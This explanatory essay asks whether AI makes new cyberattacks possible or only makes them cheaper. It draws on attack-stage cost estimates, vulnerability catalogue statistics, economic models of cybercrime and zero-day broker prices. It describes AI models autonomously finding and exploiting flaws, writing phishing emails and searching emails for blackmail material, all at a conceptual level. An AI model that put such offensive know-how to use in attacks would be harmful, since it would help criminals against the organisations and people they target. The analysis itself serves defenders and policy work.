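# Does AI expand which cyberattacks are possible or only make them cheaper?

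## How a cyberattack is made and where AI enters

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. Criminal gangs do it for money, intelligence services for secrets, and some hobbyists for the challenge. Ambitious attacks have long depended on highly skilled people, who are rare.

AI systems can now do a good deal of this work. The most important here are AI agents, which are models that run tools and take many steps towards a goal with little or no human help. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By September Google was warning that hackers were using agents for stages of real attacks, as Ofonagoro reported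 in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). People disagree about whether this makes new attacks possible or only makes old ones cheaper.

### A flaw, its exploit and its patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, the software on an office's file server might have a flaw that lets an outsider read files without a password. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability and building a dependable exploit for it are separate jobs, and an attacker who does the first may still fail at the second.

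An attacker may need more than one exploit. Someone who can read the office's files might need a second vulnerability to gain administrator control of the server. Several exploits joined together form an exploit chain. CSIS notes that many of the most serious exploits Mythos produced were chains. Each link gives defenders another chance to catch the intruder.

While the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. An exploit that uses such a flaw is also called a zero-day. No patch, or corrected piece of software, exists yet, so the office can't protect itself by updating. Then a researcher reports the flaw, and the maker publishes a patch on 1 March. The flaw is now an N-day, which means it is publicly known but some systems still lack the fix. The office installs the patch on 13 April. During this 43-day patch gap,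 an attacker doesn't need to discover a flaw, because this one is public and the server is still vulnerable.

The median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days in the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon attributed the increase to the growing number of flaws that organisations have to deal with. Its data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so slow patching is an existing weakness that attackers using AI can exploit.

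### The public record of flaws

Most evidence about vulnerabilities identifies them by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE system, explains it in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An approved organisation, often the software's maker, assigns the number and writes a short description with at least one public reference. MITRE, a non-profit, then posts the record.

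The catalogue gained a record 48,185 entries in 2025, according to Trend Micro (2026), and the count for 2026 had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. A CVE number records that somebody found and reported a flaw, not whether anyone has used it in an attack, so this increase does not mean that the danger has doubled.

CISA keeps a second, much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It includes a flaw only if the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that someone has used it against a real system, and there is a clear remedy such as an update. CISA counts failed attempts too, even one against a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers. It doesn't count scanning for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration.

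CISA had added 324 flaws to the KEV in 2026 by 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Some of those may have older CVE numbers, so dividing the year's KEV additions by its new CVEs gives only a rough proportion. CISA had earlier estimated, in *BOD 22-01*, that attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Both numbers are better read as minimums, because an attack that nobody notices leaves no evidence for the list and a flaw with no remedy doesn't qualify.

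Even flaws on the KEV stay open for a long time. Organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, Help Net Security reports. In June, CISA (2026) issued new rules for US federal agencies that rank flaws by four criteria, including whether the affected machine is exposed and whether attackers can automate the exploit. Agencies must fix any flaw that meets all four within three days, according to CyberScoop. CISA gave AI as one reason for the urgency, since it may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

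### The steps, and what each has cost

Security people commonly divide an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used these stages to work out where human effort goes. They asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen notorious attacks without AI, including Stuxnet (2010), the WannaCry ransomware (2017) and the Equifax data breach (2017).

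The experts imagined an attacker of median skill by Google's standards and estimated how many days of work each stage would take, along with any other expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources | Average cost as a bottleneck |
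|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% | $45,000 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit or malware | 9 | 36% | $207,000 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% | $16,000 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to gain access | 4 | 10% | $19,000 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% | $8,000 |
| Command and control | Directs the foothold from outside | 3 | 6% | $17,000 |
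| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The last figure comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the average drops to $16,500. All these figures are estimates by one or two experts per attack, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose the attacks because they did, or could have done, exceptional harm. The estimates are a decent guide to which steps are expensive relative to the others, but they are little help in estimating the price of an ordinary ransomware attack.

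An attack starts with the choice of a target. Attackers have to learn who works there, what software the organisation runs and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Most of this doesn't require exceptional skill, but it takes time, which limits how many targets a group can study properly. Language models are well suited to this work because much of it is reading. CSIS describes a case in which Microsoft found that North Korean groups had used them to research published vulnerabilities and profile valuable targets.

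Next the attacker needs a way in. The expensive way is to find a zero-day, which can take an expert months and depends heavily on luck, because nobody knows beforehand whether a given program contains a useful flaw. An AI agent can keep reading code for as long as someone pays for the computing. According to CSIS, Mythos found thousands of serious zero-days during testing.

The cheap way to break in is to use a stolen password. Criminals collect passwords in bulk with malware, and middlemen called initial access brokers package and sell them to buyers, who need very little expertise. Help Net Security reports that half of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data with an earlier password leak had suffered it within 95 days of the attack.

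If the way in is a software flaw, someone must turn it into an exploit. This has been the most expensive step, at $207,000, or about five months of the imagined expert's salary. The exploit has to work reliably on different machines and escape detection. Mythos developed working exploits in 72.4% of its attempts during testing, according to CSIS. This is strong evidence that AI can take over skilled labour at this step, but it doesn't show whether the best human teams could have developed the same exploits.

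Breaking into a system often depends on a person making a mistake, such as clicking on a link or believing a caller claiming to be from the IT department. Attackers have had to choose between writing one careful message and sending many clumsy ones. AI removes much of that trade-off. CSIS reports that Microsoft found people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones.

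The first machine an intruder reaches seldom holds anything valuable, so the intruder looks for more passwords and machines while trying not to set off alarms. Attackers have been limited at this step by their patience and by how much attention skilled operators can give. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts the median time intruders spent inside a network before detection in 2025 at 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. An AI agent doesn't get bored, and one operator could in principle run many at once.

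Attackers have found ways to speed up without AI, though. Criminal groups often specialise, with one breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack. The median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that in many cases the first group installs the second group's malware automatically. A faster attack is therefore weak evidence that the attackers used AI, unless there is other evidence that they did.

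The last step is the theft or the damage. A spy has to pick out the few documents that matter from a very large store, and Rodriguez and colleagues found in Google's records of misuse that attackers have already asked AI models for help with that. Ransomware gangs increasingly destroy backups so that the victim can't recover without paying. Damaging a power grid or a factory is harder, because the attacker has to understand the physical process as well as the computers that run it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and critical infrastructure, such attacks still require engineering knowledge of the particular site. More generally, the survey argues that AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs at several steps, but that someone must still have access to the target, check the AI's output and exercise judgement. Experiments can test how much of this AI agents can now do for themselves.

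### Attacks that need no new vulnerability

Many intrusions involve no exploit. Kutscher reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Voice phishing accounted for 11%, and another 10% began with access left over from an earlier compromise. Stolen credentials accounted for 9% and email phishing for 6%, according to SecurityWeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports almost the same share for exploits, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier.

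Those shares cover N-days as well as zero-days, so the share that required someone to discover a new vulnerability is even smaller. Intruders also don't always need malicious software once they are inside. CSIS notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved none.

This affects how much we can conclude from a test of AI's hacking ability. A model that never finds a zero-day could still do a lot of harm by writing better phishing messages or working through a list of unpatched servers. A gang that can already buy a password to get in would gain little from a model that is very good at finding zero-days.

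### Two answers

One answer to the title question is that AI makes possible some attacks that no human team could have carried out at any realistic cost or in any useful time. The other is that AI only makes familiar attacks cheaper, faster and easier for less skilled people to carry out.

CSIS argues that AI only makes cyberattacks cheaper, calling the shift "a change in timelines, not in type". But much of its evidence about real attackers dates from 2025, and it accepts that Mythos may be the next step in what is technically possible. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives both answers. It says AI is "rapidly expanding what is possible" for attackers and defenders, but attributes the near-term danger mostly to attacks requiring less money and expertise. It also points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to protect everything,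 and that attackers' work is easier to speed up because defenders have to coordinate across teams and test patches before installing them.

If AI expands which cyberattacks are possible, the hardest attacks deserve the closest attention. A single well-documented attack beyond the reach of the best human teams would matter a great deal, and counts of ordinary breaches might give no warning of it. If AI only makes attacks cheaper, the important numbers are how many people can attack, how often they do it and how quickly defenders patch.

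Making existing cyberattacks cheaper could be as worrying as making new ones possible. If AI cut the cost of preparing an exploit from $207,000 to $2,000, none of the thirteen attacks in the Google study would become newly possible, since people have already carried out all of them. But a group could prepare about a hundred exploits for the old price of one, and groups that couldn't afford one before could start trying.

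*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models AI's contribution in three parts: a better chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack better-defended targets. The third is hard to classify because it can be a new capability for one attacker but not for others. A small gang might break into a well-defended company for the first time, even though an intelligence service could have done the same years ago.

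## Telling a new capability from a cheaper one

Whether an attack is possible depends on who is attacking and how long they have. An intelligence service may already have been able to carry out a break-in that is new for a small gang. It also helps to separate four effects that AI can have, because a piece of evidence rarely shows all of them.

### The four effects

A ceiling effect means AI makes possible an attack that no human team could have carried out at a realistic cost or in a useful time. A cost effect means AI lowers the money or labour needed for an attack that people could already carry out. A speed effect means AI makes an attack, or one of its steps, faster. A skill-floor effect means AI lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

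Suppose an expert needs four weeks to build an exploit for the flaw in an office's file server. If an AI agent builds the same exploit for a tenth of the expert's pay, it has a cost effect. If it finishes overnight, it also has a speed effect, and if a teenager with no training can run it, it has a skill-floor effect too. But it has no ceiling effect, because the expert could have built the exploit without AI.

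These effects often occur together, but they don't have to. An agent could do an expert's month of work in a day but cost as much in computing as the expert's salary. Some steps barely speed up. Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a hard drive encrypts at the same speed whether a person or an AI gives the command, and that phishing has to wait for someone to fall for it.

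The skill-floor effect is older than AI. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls the "script kiddies", who attacked computers they didn't understand with tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. He also worries that people who skip the long training don't learn the professional norms that come with it. If he is right, a lower skill floor changes what sort of people attack as well as how many.

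*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, divides the subject differently, into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. It argues that an AI agent needs to excel at only one of these to be useful. That seems right, but it means a useful agent may not make any new attacks possible.

### Possible for whom, and how soon?

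We can compare an AI-assisted attack with what anyone could do without AI, what the same attacker could do without it, or what people could do without it in the time available.

The comparison with anyone is the strictest because it measures AI against the human frontier, the hardest attacks that the best human teams can carry out. Only a ceiling effect goes beyond that frontier.

A capability is more likely to count as new when it is compared with what a particular attacker could do before. A gang that could never build its own exploits, and now can, has a new capability even if the most skilled humans could already build them. This comparison may matter most to the gang's victims.

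Time complicates both. Suppose a software maker publishes a patch and the office installs it 43 days later. A team that needs 60 days to build an exploit for the flaw would be too late, but with AI it builds one in two days and gets in. If even the best human teams would have needed 60 days, nobody could have made this attack without AI, which is a ceiling effect. If one of them could have built the exploit in a week, AI had only a speed effect.

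News about AI often makes another comparison, with earlier AI models. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes an expert-level cryptography task of a kind that until recently separated leading models from real experts. The first model to solve such a task has raised the limit of what AI can do, but it hasn't gone beyond what humans can do, because experts can already do such work. A result at expert level is good evidence that AI can replace scarce labour, but it isn't evidence of a ceiling effect unless the model also did the work faster than any expert could and the time mattered.

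### Four questions to ask about a finding

1. Had a human team already done this, or something equally hard?
2. What did it cost, and what would it have cost without AI?
3. How long did it take, and how long would people have needed?
4. How much skill did the people using the AI have?

An attack carried out with AI does not show a new capability if a human team had already done the same thing, unless AI did it within a deadline that no team could have met. Even when no known human team has carried out the attack, we can't conclude that none could, because people may never have tried or a government may have done it in secret.

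To judge whether an agent saves money or time, we need a human figure for comparison. If an agent finds a flaw for $50, we learn little unless we know what an expert would have charged. The $50 should also include the failed runs and the wages of anyone who checked the output. Experts usually run published tests, and an expert who picks the target and discards the agent's mistakes contributes a lot of skill. A success under those conditions doesn't show that a novice would succeed.

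The US National Academies' 2026 consultation describes AI as expanding what attackers can do. The gains it describes are in speed, cost and the skill floor, because attackers' work takes fewer steps and less time, and therefore less money and expertise. Nadya Bliss, who co-wrote the consultation, made the skill-floor claim directly in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026). She said an attacker used to have to be sophisticated to launch a sophisticated attack, and "now that is no longer true".

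The consultation comes closer to a ceiling effect when it describes agents that probe large systems, test rare corner cases and change tactics at machine speed. Such agents might find attacks that no human team would find in any useful time. That is a reason to expect such attacks, but it isn't an example of one. The consultation also warns of attacks on a scale that human defenders couldn't handle. Those would be very dangerous, but human attackers might also be able to carry them out.

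The National Academies designed the consultation to inform decisions quickly, without formal findings or recommendations. According to the consultation, there are also no widely accepted frameworks for measuring how well AI performs offensive tasks. The consultation is therefore better evidence of how experts think AI helps attackers than of how much AI helps them.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth making when the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley develops this rule in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. The gain must be averaged over all attempts, including failures, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money.

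Here is an invented example. There are 1,000 small businesses, and breaking into any one of them would earn a criminal $2,000. One attempt in ten succeeds, so each attempt earns $200 on average. What the criminal does depends on the cost of an attempt:

| Cost per target | Average gain per target | Result of attacking all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $200 | Loss of $4,800,000 |
| $250 | $200 | Loss of $50,000 |
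| $150 | $200 | Profit of $50,000 |
| $50 | $200 | Profit of $150,000 |

If attacking each target takes $5,000 of skilled labour, a sensible criminal attacks none of the businesses. At $50, the criminal attacks all of them, and about 100 lose money. The change is sudden, because cutting the cost by 95%, from $5,000 to $250, produces no attacks, but cutting it by another $100 leads the criminal to attack every business. If AI gets cheaper for a long time and no attacks follow, that is therefore only weak evidence that none will. Real targets differ in value and in how well they defend themselves, so the real change would be less sudden.

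A better success rate couldn't have made this attack profitable, because even if every attempt succeeded, the criminal would earn $2,000 for each $5,000 spent. A bank worth $1 million to the criminal was already worth attacking at the old price, since a 10% chance of $1 million is worth $100,000. Cheaper attacks create new victims only among targets whose average gain lies between the new cost and the old one.

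The example overstates the criminal's profit because it assumes that anyone who breaks into an account can take the money. Herley argues that getting the money out is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves have needed "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Mules, not passwords, were in short supply. If cashing out cost the criminal $1,500 per successful break-in, each success would be worth $500, the average gain would be $50, and the $50 attack would only break even.

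Finding the right victims is hard too. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. Few tests are that good. By his figures, a mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women with breast cancer as in women without it. If AI cut the cost of each attack a hundredfold, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and the feature would have to be only five times as common. Cheaper attacks therefore make it less important to choose victims well.

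### Google DeepMind's measure: the cost of each stage

If cost decides who gets attacked, a test of AI should measure cost. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this in 2025, arguing that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a "cost collapse" in stages of an attack that had been slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise.

Their method resembles measuring inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. They went through more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each type, they identify the bottleneck stages and test AI on tasks from them. The tests are meant to record how long the AI takes compared with a person or an ordinary tool, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task on other targets.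 They then combine the results into a score for how much the AI lowers the cost of attacking.

The first model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and they concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. That result is long out of date, but the method is still good because it connects a model's test score to what the model would change for an attacker.

It also shows how many stages must get cheaper before the total cost of an attack falls very far. In their survey of historical attacks, preparing the exploit or malware took 36% of resources on average. If our criminal's $5,000 divides the same way, an AI that did this stage for free would cut the cost to $3,200, and the criminal would still attack nobody. Installing a lasting foothold took only 3%, but that comes to $150, three times the whole budget for a $50 attack. Getting from $5,000 to $50 requires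 AI to take over nearly all the human work at every stage. The shares for small-scale crime will differ, but one impressive result at one stage isn't enough to tell whether the whole attack has become cheap enough to carry out.

The framework is less suited to finding ceiling effects. A price index has trouble with a product that didn't exist last year, since there is no old price to compare. Similarly, a basket of known attack types can show that those attacks have become cheaper, but could miss a new type. The vocabulary can also mislead. Rodriguez and colleagues use "capability uplift" for AI that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, which is a skill-floor effect, and "throughput uplift" for greater speed and scale.

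### Making ordinary people worth attacking

AI can also change which attacks make money by raising the value of each victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals have always had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using one crude attack on millions of people. Almost nobody could do both, but language models might make it possible because they can read and adapt to each victim's data without a person's help.

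Carlini and colleagues calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The attacker pays that cost once, so popular software is the natural target. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. This has kept obscure software fairly safe, even though it is often badly written.

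To see whether AI changes this, the researchers gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported possible flaws in 54. The researchers checked the reports by hand and found that 19 were correct and that three of the flaws were severe. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per severe flaw, without counting the researchers' time. They judged that too expensive for criminals, given how few people used each extension. A competent person could probably have found these flaws but had little reason to look, which shows why "no human had found it" is weak evidence for a ceiling effect.

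Another experiment tested whether AI could tailor blackmail to the victim. The researchers gave a model about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Without help, it found that one employee was having an affair. Running the model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. A person could have done the same job, but it would have taken about 1,400 hours at ten seconds per email. AI made the search cheaper and faster, so criminals might now blackmail people whose emails weren't worth searching before.

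Carlini and colleagues concluded that none of their attacks was likely to be profitable yet, and that the remaining question was whether they would earn more than they cost. They expected costs to keep falling. By then, a small model could pick out passwords in the Enron emails better than the original GPT-4, for less than a hundredth of the price. They also assumed that models were poor at finding zero-days in popular software, but Mythos has since found thousands. This strengthens their economic argument but weakens their judgement that the models of the time would do little for governments and other well-funded, skilled attackers. They based that judgement on models being worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

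### Is a large enough fall in cost a new capability?

Some people think that once an attack becomes cheap enough, it makes no sense to say it was possible all along. Irregular, an AI security company, bases its version of this argument on what it calls attacker scarcity. A software company with 50 employees has faced little risk of an expert, targeted break-in, even if its security is poor, because the few people able to do it had better targets. If AI makes that expertise cheap, the company will face a kind of attack it has never had to plan for. Irregular has a commercial interest in this warning, but research from long before modern AI supports the premise. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a criminal who could get into an occasional bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would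 cost far more than the names are worth, so hardly anyone needs to worry about this attack. Many more people would need to worry if an AI agent could find each name for a cent.

The reply is that the attack hasn't changed, so the defences against it still work. A password that isn't based on your dog's name protects you as well against a million AI agents as against one criminal. When the Five Eyes intelligence partners warned about AI hacking in the summer of 2026, they gave the same advice security professionals had given for years, according to Schneier on Security. A new attack capability might require defences that nobody has built yet.

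Lohn expresses this reply mathematically. Suppose a target has *n* layers of defence, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt gets through every layer with probability *pⁿ*, so the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ. When this chance is small, it is roughly *N* × *pⁿ*. The risk then grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but each added layer multiplies it by *p*. Even if each layer fails 43% of the time, adding six layers cancels out a hundredfold increase in attempts, and adding 17 cancels out a millionfold increase.

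In the invented example, the defenders need fewer than that. The $50 attack loses money on average once its success rate falls below 2.5%, and two more of these leaky layers would cut the rate from 10% to under 2%.

The weak point is the assumption that layers fail independently. If the same trick defeats several layers, they count as one. Attackers may also learn from their failures. In Lohn's most pessimistic version, each layer stops one attempt and never works again, so ten layers fall after about 20 attempts. Defenders then have to catch the attacker early. Lohn calculates that if each layer took 20 attempts to break and defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, there would be less than a 5% chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers would get through 15 layers. Doubling the chance of noticing would cut that risk to about one in 100 million. But this assumes that defenders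 repair every broken layer whenever they catch someone. A bank may manage that, but the 50-person company probably can't, and it is the kind of target that becomes worth attacking when attacks get cheaper.

The reply is right about individual attacks. Before AI, our criminal could have attacked all 1,000 businesses and broken into about 100 of them by spending $5 million, which many governments could easily afford. The attacks would have earned only $200,000, but they were possible, so the fall to $50 is a cost effect. Even so, the danger to the businesses is new, and it is as large as it would be if the attacks had been impossible before.

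The case for a new capability is stronger when we look at a whole campaign instead of a single attack. Suppose a tailored scam takes a skilled person five hours per victim. Aiming one at each of 100 million people would take 500 million hours, or 250,000 people working full-time for a year. No criminal group could hire that many people, and it's hard to imagine a government doing so. If AI agents could run that campaign, it would be a new capability, even though each scam was of a familiar kind. To show that this had happened, we would need evidence that the attackers tailored each attempt, and that they did so for more people than any human workforce could have handled. Counting victims wouldn't be enough, because spam and computer worms reached millions of people long before AI.

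## Reading the prices paid for zero-day exploits

If AI makes exploits easier to find and build, we might expect them to sell for less. Governments were buying zero-days long before AI could find any, so we can compare today's prices with older ones. But most published prices are offers, not sales, and a price depends on much more than the cost of the work.

### Who buys and sells

Usually a researcher finds a flaw, builds an exploit and sells it to an exploit broker, a firm that resells exploits, mostly to governments. The broker may turn the exploit into a finished tool before reselling it. The final customers are intelligence, police and military agencies. They want a guaranteed period of covert access, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, so brokers don't tell the software's maker about the flaw.

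The best-known brokers are Zerodium, which sold mainly to agencies in NATO countries, Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero in Russia. Some companies, such as the US defence contractor Trenchant, develop exploits and sell them directly to governments. Software makers also buy flaws to fix them, and Apple has doubled its top reward to $2 million. Criminals trade exploits on underground forums.

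Outsiders see little of this market. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the supply chain and identifies their opacity as a gap in government policy. Even sellers may not know where an exploit ends up. One man who sold code to Operation Zero later found that a South Korean broker was using it, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

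### Four kinds of price

An advertised maximum is the most a broker says it will pay for an exploit that meets all its conditions. Advertising one costs almost nothing, and the broker may never have to pay it. SecurityWeek reported that in September 2023 the broker Operation Zero raised its offer for an exploit chain that takes over a phone from $200,000 to $20 million. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, called this "irrationally high" in CPO Magazine. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a list of about 150 prices compiled largely by AI agents, reports that Operation Zero's founder had cut the offer to $2.5 million by August 2025.

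The best recent examples of contract prices, the amounts buyers have agreed to pay, come from a criminal case. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to the broker Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zero Day reports that three of his contracts were worth about $240,000 (2022), $2 million (December 2023) and $500,000 (June 2025). Court records describe the $2 million as consistent with an offer Operation Zero had advertised in September 2023, so brokers do sometimes agree to pay what they advertise.

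A seller may receive less than the agreed price. For the last exploit, Operation Zero was to pay $300,000 first and $100,000 on each of two later dates. Williams's contracts totaled more than $4 million, but the records confirm only about $1.3 million in upfront payments. The compilation divides that $1.3 million by eight and contrasts the result, about $162,000 per exploit, with the $20 million offer. This comparison is misleading because the contracts averaged about $500,000 per exploit, and the public records don't show what the components attacked, so we can't tell which advertised price to compare them with.

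The same tools were also worth different amounts to different people. Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

Some prices come from leaked internal documents. Documents leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it paid one Russian researcher $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 for three Adobe Flash exploits. It also negotiated an Adobe Reader exploit down from $100,000 to $80,500 and a Windows exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000. These figures are reliable and unusually detailed, but they are more than ten years old and come from a single buyer.

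The least reliable prices are rumours, such as those in anonymous adverts on criminal forums. In April 2026 a seller wanted $17,000 for exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense was offering up to $7 million, about 400 times as much, for an iPhone exploit chain. Most likely, the seller's exploit didn't do what the advert said. Other asking prices are closer to Crowdfense's offers. In Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), one seller wants $105,000 for an exploit for the website software WordPress, for which Crowdfense offers $500,000. Another wants $200,000 for an exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email server, for which Crowdfense offers $250,000.

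The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied criminal adverts from January to October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours, but the researchers gave no independent confirmation that the exploits worked, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the flaws on offer had never been publicly described. That could mean almost nobody else found these flaws, or that many of them didn't exist. Flaws advertised in October had also had little time to become public.

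A broker's advertised maximums can be higher or lower than what exploits sell for. According to the compilation, brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of them. However, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage in which one research firm told RAND, a US research organisation, that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. A published list is therefore more useful for following one broker's offers over time than for learning what an exploit sold for.

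### Published offers since 2015

The table shows the highest published offers for exploit chains that take over a phone. The early figures come mostly from the compilation. Reisinger (2016) reported Zerodium's September 2016 price increase, and Security Affairs reported the company's September 2019 price list.

| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | Defunct |
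| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | – | Defunct |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2 million | Defunct |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | Replaced in 2024 |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | Defunct |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | Cut in 2025 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million | Still on offer in spring |
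| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Broker under US sanctions |

Crowdfense's highest offer in 2024 was $9 million, for an exploit chain that an attacker could deliver by text message without the victim doing anything, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The compilation also cites an August 2025 TechCrunch report that a new start-up was offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone.

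Few of these brokers still publish a usable list. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, an April 2026 report from Trend Micro's business division, includes Zerodium's last list only as a historical reference and describes the website of Nvwa, a Chinese buyer, as defunct. The United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero on 24 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie. Crowdfense's list was still online but dated from 2024. These lists therefore cannot show how the market reacted to Mythos or later models.

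Some listed prices did rise steeply before then. Crowdfense's 2024 offer for an iPhone chain was 14 times Zerodium's first one in 2015, although some of that difference may come from comparing two brokers. Offers for other products rose much less. Crowdfense offered up to $1.5 million for Chrome on Windows in 2019 and the same amount for a desktop Chrome chain in 2024. It offered only $100,000 for remote access to a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, which can let an attacker into a whole company.

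### What pushes prices up or down

Cheaper discovery lowers prices only if it makes sellers compete. Williams stole what he sold, so he had almost no production costs. He still obtained a contract for $2 million, presumably because Operation Zero had no cheaper way to get the same thing. A researcher who cuts costs with AI can likewise keep the savings as profit, unless many others can offer something similar.

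Even before AI, the labour of writing an exploit accounted for only a small part of the highest prices. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, found that building a working exploit took a median of 22 days after a suitable flaw was found. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, that is about $30,000 of work. Finding the flaw can cost far more because many searches fail, but much of a seven-figure price still comes from scarcity and how much the buyer values access.

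AI has made some searches cheap. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that the cost of finding one critical Chrome flaw fell from $43 in July 2026 to $4 in September. We can't compare that cost with Crowdfense's $1.5 million, which is an offer for a working chain. Ellis argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026) that people confuse a flaw, a part of an exploit, a chain and access to a target, which are four products with four prices. Chains may be getting easier to build too. The security company XBOW built one for Chrome in six days with AI's help, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026).

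But better defences raise prices. When Zerodium first offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits in 2019, it said Google's and Samsung's security teams had made full Android exploit chains very hard and slow to develop. Defenders now have AI too, so AI could raise the price of exploits for the flaws that remain.

Prices also depend on demand. Operation Zero attributed its hundredfold increase in 2023 to "high demand on the market". But known attacks have not surged to match. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tracked 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Governments may be buying more exploits without anyone noticing their use, or paying more for about the same number.

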